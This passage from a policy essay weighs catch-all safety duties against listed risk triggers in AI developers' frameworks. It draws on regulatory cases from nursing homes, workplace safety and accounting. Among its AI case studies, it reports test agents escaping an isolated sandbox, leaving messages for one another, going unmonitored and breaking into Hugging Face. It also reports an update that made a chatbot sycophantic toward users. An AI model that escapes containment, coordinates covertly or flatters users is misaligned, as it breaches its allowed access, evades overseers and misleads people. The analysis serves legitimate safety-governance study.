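| 2 | Who must act, and what record remains | The chief executive will sign a written decision listing the dangers considered, how we searched for others, and any staff dissent. |
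| 3 | What standard applies | The chief executive may approve only if a safety case shows that total risk, with an allowance for unlisted dangers, is below a limit we have already published, and no other reason makes the risk unacceptable. |
| 4 | What action follows, and by when | Without approval, the run or release will not start. If it is already under way, we will suspend it within 24 hours. |
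| 5 | Review of all six parts | An outside reviewer will see the full decision before it takes effect, may speak to any employee, and will publish whether they agree and what access we refused. |

Stage 1 lets an outsider ask to see the decision behind a release, because releasing a model without one is now a breach regardless of what anyone believed. The drawback is that the company must make many decisions about models that nobody is worried about. It also has to define "major", and a definition based on computing power could miss a small training run that produces a dangerous ability.

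With stage 2, an auditor can compare the signed decision with what staff were writing at the time. But people who expect a critic to read their doubts may not write them down, especially if a fine could follow, as it can in California when a developer breaks its own framework.

Stage 3 changes the most. An auditor no longer has to decide how much risk is acceptable, only whether the company respected its own limit and whether the safety case holds up. But a precise-looking total can hide a guess about unlisted dangers, and an executive with a bad feeling about a model might defer to the total anyway. The last words of the stage therefore keep the original open duty, so that a company cannot defend a reckless release by pointing out that the sum came to 0.9%. Covering dangers that no estimate captures in this way also brings back some of the original vagueness. A company unwilling to publish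 a number could instead ask whether a hazard was recognised and a remedy feasible, as American workplace-safety law does, but a new danger might not count as recognised.

Stage 4 requires the company to halt when in doubt. This is fairly easy to verify, because an outsider can often see whether a release happened. Karnofsky would resist this stage most, since the company would have to stop even if less careful rivals carried on. It also gives the company more to lose by answering honestly, which renews the pressure to conclude that the risk is acceptable.

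In Stage 5, someone with less at stake reviews the judgement. This takes time and reduces confidentiality, and good reviewers are scarce. In this draft, the reviewer can disagree publicly but cannot stop the release. A veto would be safer if the reviewer were competent, but it would in effect be a private licensing system, and few companies are likely to volunteer for one.

Anthropic's policy includes most of stage 2 and parts of stages 1 and 5. It has no published risk limit, and its only promises to delay depend on what competitors do. The EU Code goes further on stages 3 and 4, although each developer proposes its own standard. Nobody has yet adopted the whole clause, so the case for it rests on how its parts have worked separately.

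### When the process becomes paperwork

A company could do all of this and change nothing. A process duty is a specific rule about procedure, and like any specific rule it can encourage box-ticking. Staff can copy last quarter's list of dangers, record that nobody dissented and attach a safety case that no executive reads.

Safeguards can exist on paper but not in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. They stayed off for about two months after Anthropic published a Risk Report in February. The reporting process still deserves some credit, because the public learned of the gap from the August report. Anthropic's policy requires each report to cover noteworthy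 cases where its safeguards departed from what the previous report described. A vaguer promise to manage risk responsibly would have given the company less reason to disclose the gap.

An outsider can also look for signs that the paperwork affects decisions. If a serious process would delay or alter one decision in ten, the chance of 50 in a row passing untouched would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If a company published how many of its decisions had changed, critics could spot such a run and ask for an explanation. Perhaps its models really were safe, or its staff had fixed the problems before the formal decision. A cynical company could also make trivial changes to improve its figures. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer has to read the drafts and talk to the people who wrote them.

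## Whether serious events have fallen outside the lists

Every argument for a catch-all clause depends on the premise that a list of dangers will eventually miss something serious. Three events from 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence for this: OpenAI's models broke into another company, OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and Anthropic restricted the release of a model with unusual hacking ability. These events are useful mainly as near misses, because none caused anything near the harm that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent, which is thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

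### Three kinds of miss

The simplest way for a list to miss a serious event is to omit the harm. A list can also include the harm but impose no duty until a later stage, such as release, which leaves testing uncovered. Or the list can include the right capability at the right stage, but the developer underestimates how much of it the model has, so the duty is never triggered.

These failures call for different remedies. A catch-all clause is the obvious remedy for a harm nobody listed. If a duty starts too late, the developer can move it earlier without a general clause. Underestimating a model's abilities is the hardest failure to fix, because a company that thinks its model cannot hack a well-defended target has no more reason to invoke a general duty than to declare a threshold crossed. The general duty's one advantage here is that it lets staff act on evidence that no test was designed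 to collect, such as a model behaving strangely.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks and ran them in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its tests on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

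The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release publicly. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had prepared for customers, was also involved.

OpenAI had listed the risk. Cybersecurity is one of the three tracked categories in its Preparedness Framework, where OpenAI had also warned that models able to bypass its sandboxes or monitoring could undermine its ability to manage every other risk.

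One listed trigger had also fired. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card* put Sol at the High threshold for cybersecurity but below Critical, because in tests it could not attack hardened targets from start to finish on its own. At High, OpenAI must have security controls during development, but most of the other duties begin at release. It must protect against a misbehaving model inside the company only for "large-scale internal deployment", and a test run may not count as one. At Critical, OpenAI would have had to halt development until it had specified strong enough safeguards. The breach therefore combined two kinds of miss, because the duties at High started too late and the Critical trigger, which would have applied in time, did not fire.

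Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* quotes a similar admission from the company's president. In its formal statement of 18 August, OpenAI said instead that it had concentrated its monitoring on the internal deployments and training runs it considered riskiest, which left some other uses of its models uncovered. Both explanations can be true, since a company that underestimates a model will not rank tests of that model among its riskiest work.

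The earlier test results may have been accurate for what they measured. In the breach, many copies of the models shared discoveries and divided up the work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says this took them well beyond what any one of them might have achieved alone. A test of a single agent could easily miss that. When OpenAI introduced Sol, it cautioned that benchmark thresholds could not capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. One of the framework's definitions of Critical is a model that can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. The breach looks a lot like that, although people could dispute whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether a group of agents counts as a model.

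### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI's framework contained no catch-all duty, but it had two looser provisions. OpenAI would review a model during development if its forecasts justified a review, and it could ask the Safety Advisory Group for an urgent decision when a severe risk developed quickly. OpenAI's published summary of the incident does not mention anyone using either provision before the breach.

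Staff could have stopped the tests without a catch-all clause. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that the company did not need to stop the run. The agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests three days later, but the leaders handling the incident did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

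This sequence of events weakens the case for general duties. People at OpenAI had worrying evidence and were free to act on it, but they decided to carry on. A clause telling them to act on unacceptable risk would have made a difference only if it had also changed their minds about the risk.

A process duty, such as requiring the company to pass every report of this kind to a named executive, might have worked better, because somebody might then have connected the observation in May with the alert in June. OpenAI's own remedies are also procedural. It is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run.

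A simple rule to monitor every test of a powerful model might have worked better still, and it would not have required anyone to foresee this particular attack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors used in its investigation with hindsight. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, describing close attention to agents' logs as the "101 of agent monitoring".

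### The gap in California's incident definitions

California's list did not cover the breach either, for a different reason. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to KQED, the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. On that reading, OpenAI did not have to report the breach to the state, and even a required report would not have been made public. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

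OpenAI's framework is based on what a model can do, whereas these definitions are based mainly on how much damage it has done. They will therefore tend to leave out near misses, which are often the best warning of something worse. The exclusion for evaluations presumably spares developers from reporting every test that deliberately gets a model to misbehave, but that reason no longer applies once a test reaches another company's servers.

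Adding a catch-all to the definition would not necessarily have covered the breach. One worded like the clause in the vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which required comparable severity, would also have excluded it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED that he still thinks the current law is strong but does not consider the work finished.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update completely on 28 April.

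OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded the model for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The model did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, though they did not specifically identify sycophancy. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

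The Preparedness Framework did not list this harm, and no trigger fired. Nine days before the rollout, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework because it did not meet the new criteria for severe harm. Keeping the category would probably not have helped, because a test of how well a model changes people's minds could easily miss a model that agrees with them too readily.

A catch-all clause in the same framework might not have helped either. OpenAI limits the framework to severe harms that are immediate or cannot feasibly be remedied. Sycophancy does harm gradually across many conversations, and OpenAI was able to withdraw the update within days. A general duty to act on catastrophic risk would not have applied unless someone had argued that many small harms added up to a catastrophe. OpenAI did have a standard against sycophancy in its Model Spec, a separate document on how its models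 should behave, but it had not turned that standard into a test that could block a release.

OpenAI's response combined two approaches that the wider debate tends to treat as rivals. It extended the list of tests it runs before release to include sycophancy. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, on qualitative evidence if necessary, even when the figures look good. This promise is close to a catch-all duty for model behaviour. Because it applies to each launch, an auditor would know when to look for a decision, but OpenAI still decides how much concern is enough to block a launch.

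### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access only to a small number of partners, including organisations that maintain important software, and restricted them to defensive cybersecurity work.

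Anthropic restricted the model largely because of its hacking ability, which had no threshold of its own in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk from the dangers the policy did list remained low. This is the clearest of the three cases of an unlisted danger.

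The danger may still have been on another list Anthropic had to follow. The EU Code of Practice, for example, names cyberattacks. For legal compliance, the company also uses a lower threshold for catastrophic risk, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The footnote mentions only the company's own policy, but legal duties may also have played a part.

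Version 3.1 of the policy, then five days old, contained no catch-all duty, only a statement that Anthropic "may consider pausing". The commitment that Anthropic had withdrawn in February might have applied, if large-scale hacking counted as catastrophic. Anthropic first gave staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, the day the February policy took effect.

Anthropic's decision supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act well without being forced to. But limiting the release was a smaller sacrifice than shelving the model, because partners could still use it. Anthropic later released a successor in two forms. It made Claude Fable 5 generally available, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and limited Claude Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards, to trusted partners.

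The system card also describes a listed threshold in the policy that Mythos Preview arguably met. The threshold applies to a model that can "significantly help" well-supported groups create weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met this description because they make such groups more productive. It decided that the threshold was meant for something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, found that the model fell short of that, and said it would probably revise the wording. This decision may well have been sensible, but it required Anthropic to rely on the purpose of its rule, as it would under a catch-all clause.

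A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, accuses the company of breaking a much more precise duty. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the report's analysis. The dispute depends partly on when Anthropic deployed the model, which outsiders can argue about using public evidence. If Anthropic had decided to sell Mythos Preview to everyone, nobody could have made a similar accusation about that decision.

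### The three cases compared

| Question | Hugging Face breach | GPT-4o update | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer's framework list the risk? | Yes, under cybersecurity | No | No, hacking had no threshold |
| Did a listed trigger fire? | High did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Critical did not | No | None that required the restriction |
| Was a catch-all duty available? | No, only optional reviews | No | No, only a statement that Anthropic "may consider pausing" |
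| Did anyone invoke a general provision? | OpenAI's summary mentions none before the breach | There was none to invoke | Anthropic said its policy did not require the decision |
| What did the company decide on its own judgement? | To continue testing after warnings | To release despite testers' doubts | To restrict the release |
| What kind of miss was it? | Duties began too late, and OpenAI underestimated the capability | Unlisted harm | Unlisted harm |

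The lists missed things that mattered, but no catch-all duty was in force in any of the three cases, so these cases don't show how well such a duty works. They show what people decided when no such duty bound them, and those decisions were wrong twice and right once. In both failures, people had noticed odd behaviour but could not easily say how dangerous it was. The evidence about Mythos Preview was much harder to dismiss, because the model had found real flaws in widely used software. If this pattern holds more generally, a catch-all clause would work best when a danger is new but obvious, and worst when the first signs are ambiguous.

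Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they are not a random sample, because the public knows about them through the companies' own disclosures. In July 2026, KQED could find only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had disclosed containment failures, and no law in force required developers to make such failures public. By 10 August, Meta had disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). Other developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them.

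The selection can also make lists look worse than they are. Suppose a list catches 95 of 100 dangers, and the public hears about all five misses but only five of the successes. Half of the known cases would then be misses, although the true rate is one in 20. Listed triggers do sometimes work. OpenAI's Critical threshold, for example, led it to pause work on Astra in August. But successes are seldom reported. A fairer test would need a company with a binding catch-all clause and a record of every time its staff considered using it, including when they decided not to.

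## Whether broad standards are judged less consistently than detailed rules

Outsiders have almost no record of judging catch-all clauses in AI, but regulators in older fields have applied similarly open duties for decades. Their experience bears on an assumption behind much of the dispute, that people often disagree when they apply vague wording to the same facts and agree more when the wording is detailed. Studies of nursing homes and accounting point against this assumption, while evidence from workplace safety gives it more support.

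Inspectors are reliable if they reach the same verdict on the same facts, and a verdict is valid if it is correct. Reliable inspectors can still reach invalid verdicts, just as a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long gives consistent but wrong measurements.

### Nursing homes in Australia and the United States

After a series of scandals, Australia introduced 31 very broad standards for nursing homes in 1987. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another called for a "homelike environment". In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) admit that they began their research thinking it inconceivable that inspectors could rate such things reliably. John Braithwaite's later theory of rules and principles grew partly out of this work.

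To test the standards, the researchers sent an experienced senior nurse as an independent rater into each of 50 homes, alongside the government's team of two or three inspectors. The two sides could not discuss the standards during the visit. Each side rated every standard as met, requiring action or requiring urgent action. They then compared their ratings, discussed the differences, and reconsidered after the home's managers had responded.

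The two sides gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88% of homes before they conferred and 94% afterwards. When the researchers added each home's ratings into a total score, the reliability coefficient between the two sides was 0.93, where 1 is perfect. About half of the disagreements arose because one side had seen something the other had missed, and the rest came from different readings of the standards.

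Two inspectors can agree often by chance if both pass most homes. If each passes 90% of homes at random, both will pass the same home 81% of the time. This does not explain the Australian results, because fewer than half of the ratings were passes on 12 of the 31 standards, and the two sides agreed about as often on failures as on passes.

American inspectors had far more detailed rules and agreed much less. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal standards, and most inspectors were also checking state rules, which brought the total to over a thousand. The Braithwaites collected three earlier studies in which two teams inspected the same homes:

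| Study | Homes | Time between visits | Agreement on breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month | Both teams cited 8% of all the breaches found |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25% of the regulations the first had cited |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of the breaches |

These percentages are not directly comparable with the Australian ones. If two teams check 500 standards and each finds 20 breaches, but only five are the same, they agree 25% of the time by the Tennessee measure. Yet they have given the same verdict on 470 standards, or 94%. The Australian system still looks better, because its inspectors also agreed on failures, but the difference is not simply 88% against 25%. Timing also matters, since the best American result came from teams that visited together, as the Australian raters did.

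Long lists of rules also create more ways to disagree, because two American inspectors could notice the same problem and record it under different rules. The Braithwaites accept this, but reply that the explanation does not help a nursing home that is treated inconsistently. A simpler test, also in the United States, supports them. When pairs of professionals in Wisconsin rated homes on just 11 criteria, fewer than the official inspectors used, their average reliability coefficient was 0.78.

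### Why the broad standards worked

The Braithwaites and their colleagues watched 103 inspections in the two countries. Their explanation starts with the fact that nobody could keep a thousand rules in mind. American inspectors forgot some entirely, and team leaders routinely ticked "met" for every rule that had not come up, without reading it. More rules also gave inspectors more discretion, because when they found a problem they could cite it under one rule, several or none, depending partly on how hard they thought the home had been trying.

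Australian teams could discuss each of the 31 standards. They listed the evidence for and against each, collected more if they had too little, and explained their ratings to the home's managers. Those managers also knew what the inspectors were looking for. Ninety-three percent of the country's directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards. When 410 directors rated their own homes, they agreed with the inspectors 92% of the time on average.

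Australian inspectors also knew that the residents' opinion was the one that mattered. Two inspectors may never agree on what counts as nice food, but they can agree on whether the residents like it. This gave them a fairly definite question to answer, even though the standard was vague. There is no comparable group to ask what "unacceptable" means in an AI framework, because the people at risk could be almost anyone, and they cannot describe a catastrophe they have not experienced.

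American managers could prepare for inspections that followed a precise protocol. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, a home could raise the count by wheeling in residents who were asleep. Some managers told the researchers that good paperwork would fool most inspectors on most standards. A developer that knows exactly which test will decide its model's status could similarly prepare for that test.

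The Braithwaites concede that their main claim "may simply not be true", because the samples were small and every study had flaws. They measured agreement only within two Australian states, and their fieldwork suggested serious inconsistency between states. That inconsistency is probably the most important problem for AI, because reviewers from different organisations and countries would have to interpret the same words.

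A greater worry is that inspectors may agree because none of them looks very hard. American inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, while Australian visits consistently missed such errors. Two Australian teams might both approve a home's handling of residents' money after a short conversation. If one team instead ran a full audit and found fraud, the teams would disagree, but their judgments would be more accurate overall. Two reviewers who read the same AI risk report could likewise agree that a model is safe because neither has tested it.

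### The general duty clause in American workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 contains a catch-all, the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The clause protects workers where no specific standard exists. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces it, and employers can challenge a citation before an independent tribunal, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), and then in federal court.

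Judges have turned the clause into a four-part test. OSHA must prove that:

1. something in the workplace presented a hazard;
2. the employer or its industry recognised the hazard;
3. the hazard caused, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm;
4. there was a feasible way to remove the hazard or materially reduce it.

For the third part, OSHA has to show only that an accident would probably be serious, not that one was likely. The employer must also have known about the dangerous conditions or been able to discover them with reasonable care.

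The D.C. Circuit applied the test in *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014). In February 2010, a killer whale called Tilikum pulled the trainer Dawn Brancheau into the water during a show in Orlando, and she drowned. OSHA had no standard for working with killer whales, so it used the general duty clause.

Brancheau's death established the first and third parts, which SeaWorld did not contest on appeal. To show that SeaWorld had recognised the hazard, OSHA relied heavily on the company's own files. Tilikum had killed a trainer in 1991, and SeaWorld had special rules for handling him. Its incident reports described other whales pulling trainers into the water, and its managers had repeatedly urged caution. SeaWorld argued that its training programme controlled the risk, but its reports showed that whales sometimes attacked without any of the warning signs trainers had learned to look for.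 On the fourth part, SeaWorld could hardly argue that protecting trainers with barriers or distance was impossible, because it had already begun doing so with Tilikum.

The court upheld the citation by two votes to one. It also rejected SeaWorld's argument that the clause was too vague to give fair notice, because the company could have anticipated measures it had used after earlier incidents. In dissent, Judge Brett Kavanaugh asked who should decide when a risk is too great for willing participants in sports and entertainment. The majority answered that Congress had already decided to protect employees.

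This verdict took nine days of evidence before OSHRC's judge and an appeal that finished more than four years after the death. The judge reduced the proposed $70,000 penalty to $7,000 because OSHA had not shown that the violation was wilful.

### Where the clause fails

Heat hazards have been much harder to judge than the hazard of working with killer whales. OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. A.H. Sturgill Roofing, Inc.* (2019) concerned a 60-year-old temporary worker who collapsed on an Ohio roof in August 2012, on his first day on the job. His body temperature had reached 105.4°F, and he died three weeks later. An OSHRC judge upheld the company's citation, but two commissioners then overturned it while a third dissented, so the four people who ruled on the evidence split evenly.

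The judge and commissioners first disagreed about whether there was a hazard, and a detailed National Weather Service chart gave them more specific points to dispute. The air temperature was about 82°F when the man collapsed. Allowing for humidity, conditions that morning reached the chart's "caution" band, the lowest of four. The judge added 15 degrees for direct sun, which moved them into the "danger" band. The majority objected that sunshine could add *up to* 15 degrees, and that OSHA had not shown how much to add. The chart applied only to "prolonged exposure" or "strenuous activity", and the majority found no proof of either. The dissenting commissioner thought half a working day was obviously prolonged.

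They also disagreed about the remedy. OSHA had listed five measures, including rest breaks, suitable clothing and a gradual introduction to working in the heat. The majority treated these as alternatives, so OSHA would lose if the company had adequately carried out even one. The majority found the company had done enough by giving the new man the lightest job and letting him rest. The dissenter read the five measures as parts of a single programme and found the company's efforts inadequate.

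Judges also disagreed about whether precautions show that a company recognised a hazard. In SeaWorld's case, the D.C. Circuit treated the company's special care around Tilikum as evidence that it recognised the danger. The majority in the roofing case said that taking care does not prove recognition. A company's precautions reveal what it fears, but if every precaution becomes evidence against it, the company has a reason to take fewer of them or stop writing them down.

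Four years later, OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. United States Postal Service* (2023) covered four heat citations issued after letter carriers fell ill in the summer of 2016. This time, the commissioners found that the heat was hazardous and held that OSHA did not have to calculate the exact probability of harm. They also read OSHA's list of remedies as a combined programme. But they cancelled all four citations, mainly because OSHA had not estimated what extra breaks, shorter outdoor hours and gradual acclimatisation would cost an employer already losing billions of dollars. In a fifth case, OSHRC again found a hazard and sent the matter back to the judge, who had already said that a workable remedy existed.

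Employers still did not know how much heat was too much. Keller and Heckman (2023), a law firm that advises employers, noted that one commissioner had called "excessive heat" vague and stressed that the decision set no criteria for recognising it. Bloomberg Law's *Postal Service’s Heat Stress OSHA Citations Overturned on Appeal* (2023) attributed OSHA's difficulties to the lack of a specific heat rule, though California has had one since 2006.

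These cases probably exaggerate the inconsistency, because employers have little reason to fight a citation that is obviously correct. OSHA can still win under the clause when the evidence is good. Business Insurance's *OSHA use of general duty clause in citations troubles commissioners* reports that the same commission upheld another general-duty citation within days of rejecting the one against the roofing company. But tribunals handle a sudden attack by an animal with a known history much more easily than a danger that increases gradually. Many AI risks are like heat, since a model usually becomes more capable gradually and nobody has agreed on when it becomes too dangerous.

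### Experiments with accounting standards

Accounting allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can give people the same facts and change only the wording of the standard. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) describes two experiments that tested when chief financial officers would report aggressively, meaning choose an accounting treatment that makes the company look better than it should. Executives applying the less precise standard agreed with one another more and were less likely to report aggressively.

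A precise threshold may encourage aggressive reporting because it shows people how far they can go. Older American accounting rules, for example, treated a lease as borrowing if it lasted at least 75% of the asset's useful life. A company that wanted to keep the debt off its balance sheet could sign a lease for 74%, provided the lease met none of the other tests for borrowing. Under a standard based on the purpose of the lease, the finance chief would have to justify the accounting treatment rather than point to the percentage.

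Oversight also mattered under the more precise standard. Executives applying it were less likely to report aggressively when they faced a strong audit committee, the group of directors that supervises financial reporting.

The experiments measured how executives apply a standard to their own company, not how consistently outsiders judge the result. Finance chiefs also know that auditors, regulators and possibly a court may examine their choices. An AI executive interpreting "unacceptable risk" in a voluntary framework faces much less outside scrutiny, so the same vague wording might not produce the same restraint.

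Outsiders may judge people more harshly for relying on broad standards, and partly with hindsight. Sennetti, Becker and Lawrence (2011), in *Does the Change to Principles-Based Accounting Increase Juror Assessments of Auditor Liability?*, asked people acting as jurors to assess auditors whose client suffered a loss. The jurors took a more negative view of auditors who had relied on a principles-based standard. Hindsight bias influenced them, although whether the loss was moderate or severe made no difference. If executives expect such treatment, that could help explain their caution under vague wording. Such treatment would also be unfair to a company that decided carefully but was unlucky.

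### Which of these conditions AI has

The broad standards that worked had a lot of support around them. Some of that support existed for AI by late 2026, but little of it applied specifically to catch-all clauses.

| What helped | Example from an older field | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judges who see many cases | Senior nurses inspecting one home after another | A few specialist groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, with a short record |
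| Access to the site and the people | Inspectors questioned nursing-home residents | Partial, and usually on terms the developer sets |
| Agreement on what the words mean | Nearly all Australian directors of nursing took a course | Limited, though the EU Code gives its signatories a common procedure |
| Accumulated decisions | Decades of rulings on the general duty clause | Almost none on catch-all clauses |
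| A recognised body of practice | Roofers' safety guides on working in heat | Growing for listed dangers, very thin for unlisted ones |
| Somebody independent to decide | OSHRC and the federal courts | The European Commission for duties under EU law, and nobody for a purely voluntary clause |

Access is improving fastest, through arrangements such as the embedded assessments at OpenAI. A body of past decisions will take much longer to build, because it requires disputes, an independent person to settle them, and published reasons. Even decades of decisions did not make clear to American employers what "excessive heat" meant. Precedents help most when new cases resemble old ones, but catch-all clauses are partly meant to cover new kinds of cases.

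Researchers could also use the nursing-home design to test how consistently experts grade AI safety frameworks. Two teams would score the same documents separately, compare their scores and then hear the company's response. The researchers would have to correct for agreement by chance. Nine of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for committing to search for unknown risks. Two graders who each gave zero to a random three-quarters of frameworks would agree on whether a framework deserved zero 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the graders agreed 80% of the time, kappa would be (0.8 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625), or about 0.47, which is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

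### Applying the four-part test to AI

If an AI developer's catch-all clause used OSHA's four-part test instead of the word "unacceptable", a reviewer would have clearer questions to answer.

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face would satisfy most of this test. The hazard was agents getting online during tests, and OpenAI's framework and its staff's earlier observations suggest the company recognised it. SeaWorld lost its case on similar evidence. A remedy was also feasible, since OpenAI already monitored some other runs. Serious harm is harder to establish, because the breach killed nobody and a reviewer would have to decide how bad a similar incident could have been. But a reviewer with the internal records would have much more to work with than the word "unacceptable".

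The test would also help when one company's list omits a danger that others include. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking when the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview, but OpenAI's framework and the EU Code both listed cyberattacks, so Anthropic could not have claimed that the industry did not recognise the hazard.

The test would do little about a danger that nobody has recognised. The GPT-4o update is a borderline case. Researchers knew about sycophancy, but the testers who disliked the new model could say only that it felt slightly off. A reviewer might reasonably decide either way whether OpenAI had recognised the problem before release. If the testers had noticed nothing and no researcher had studied sycophancy, the second part of the test would not have been met, however much harm the model later did.

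## Whether developers can be held to either kind of clause

The general duty clause in American workplace law has force because judges eventually rule on it. AI safety frameworks have only recently come under a similar outside authority. Since January 2026, California has been able to seek penalties from large developers that break their own frameworks. Within weeks, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. The accusation concerned a listed trigger, which outsiders are supposed to be able to check fairly easily.

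### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but applied the associated safeguards because it could not rule this out.

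OpenAI had three main tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, attacks on flaws in real web applications, and a complete attack on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, though the margin may have been small. OpenAI had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because its attacks were not consistent enough. On the web application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the older model scored 87% and the new one 90%, a difference of about one of the 34 challenges OpenAI ran. Still, the company announced that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High, and its critics accepted this.

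They disagreed about what High required. The table of thresholds in OpenAI's framework has one column for risks and another for safeguards. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column lists protections "against misalignment", meaning against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their work or hides its abilities. OpenAI needs these protections "for large-scale internal deployment", and the column lists no other condition. But in the risk column, the sentence about models escaping their sandboxes begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

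The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). OpenAI said a model needs these safeguards only if it combines High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

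A reader could reasonably suppose, as OpenAI does, that each safeguard is for the risk described beside it. But the safeguards column already contains one condition, and a drafter who wanted a second could have put it there. Another passage supports the Midas Project a little. In a separate table of dangers that OpenAI is still researching, the entry for long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any tracked category. Taken literally, this means a High rating is enough to require the report. OpenAI could answer that the column is headed "Potential response" and that the whole entry assumes an autonomous model.

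Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody would still have to decide whether the model was autonomous. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. When OpenAI was unsure about the model's hacking ability, it chose the more cautious answer. The framework has no rule for resolving doubts about autonomy, although OpenAI could have added one in a single sentence.

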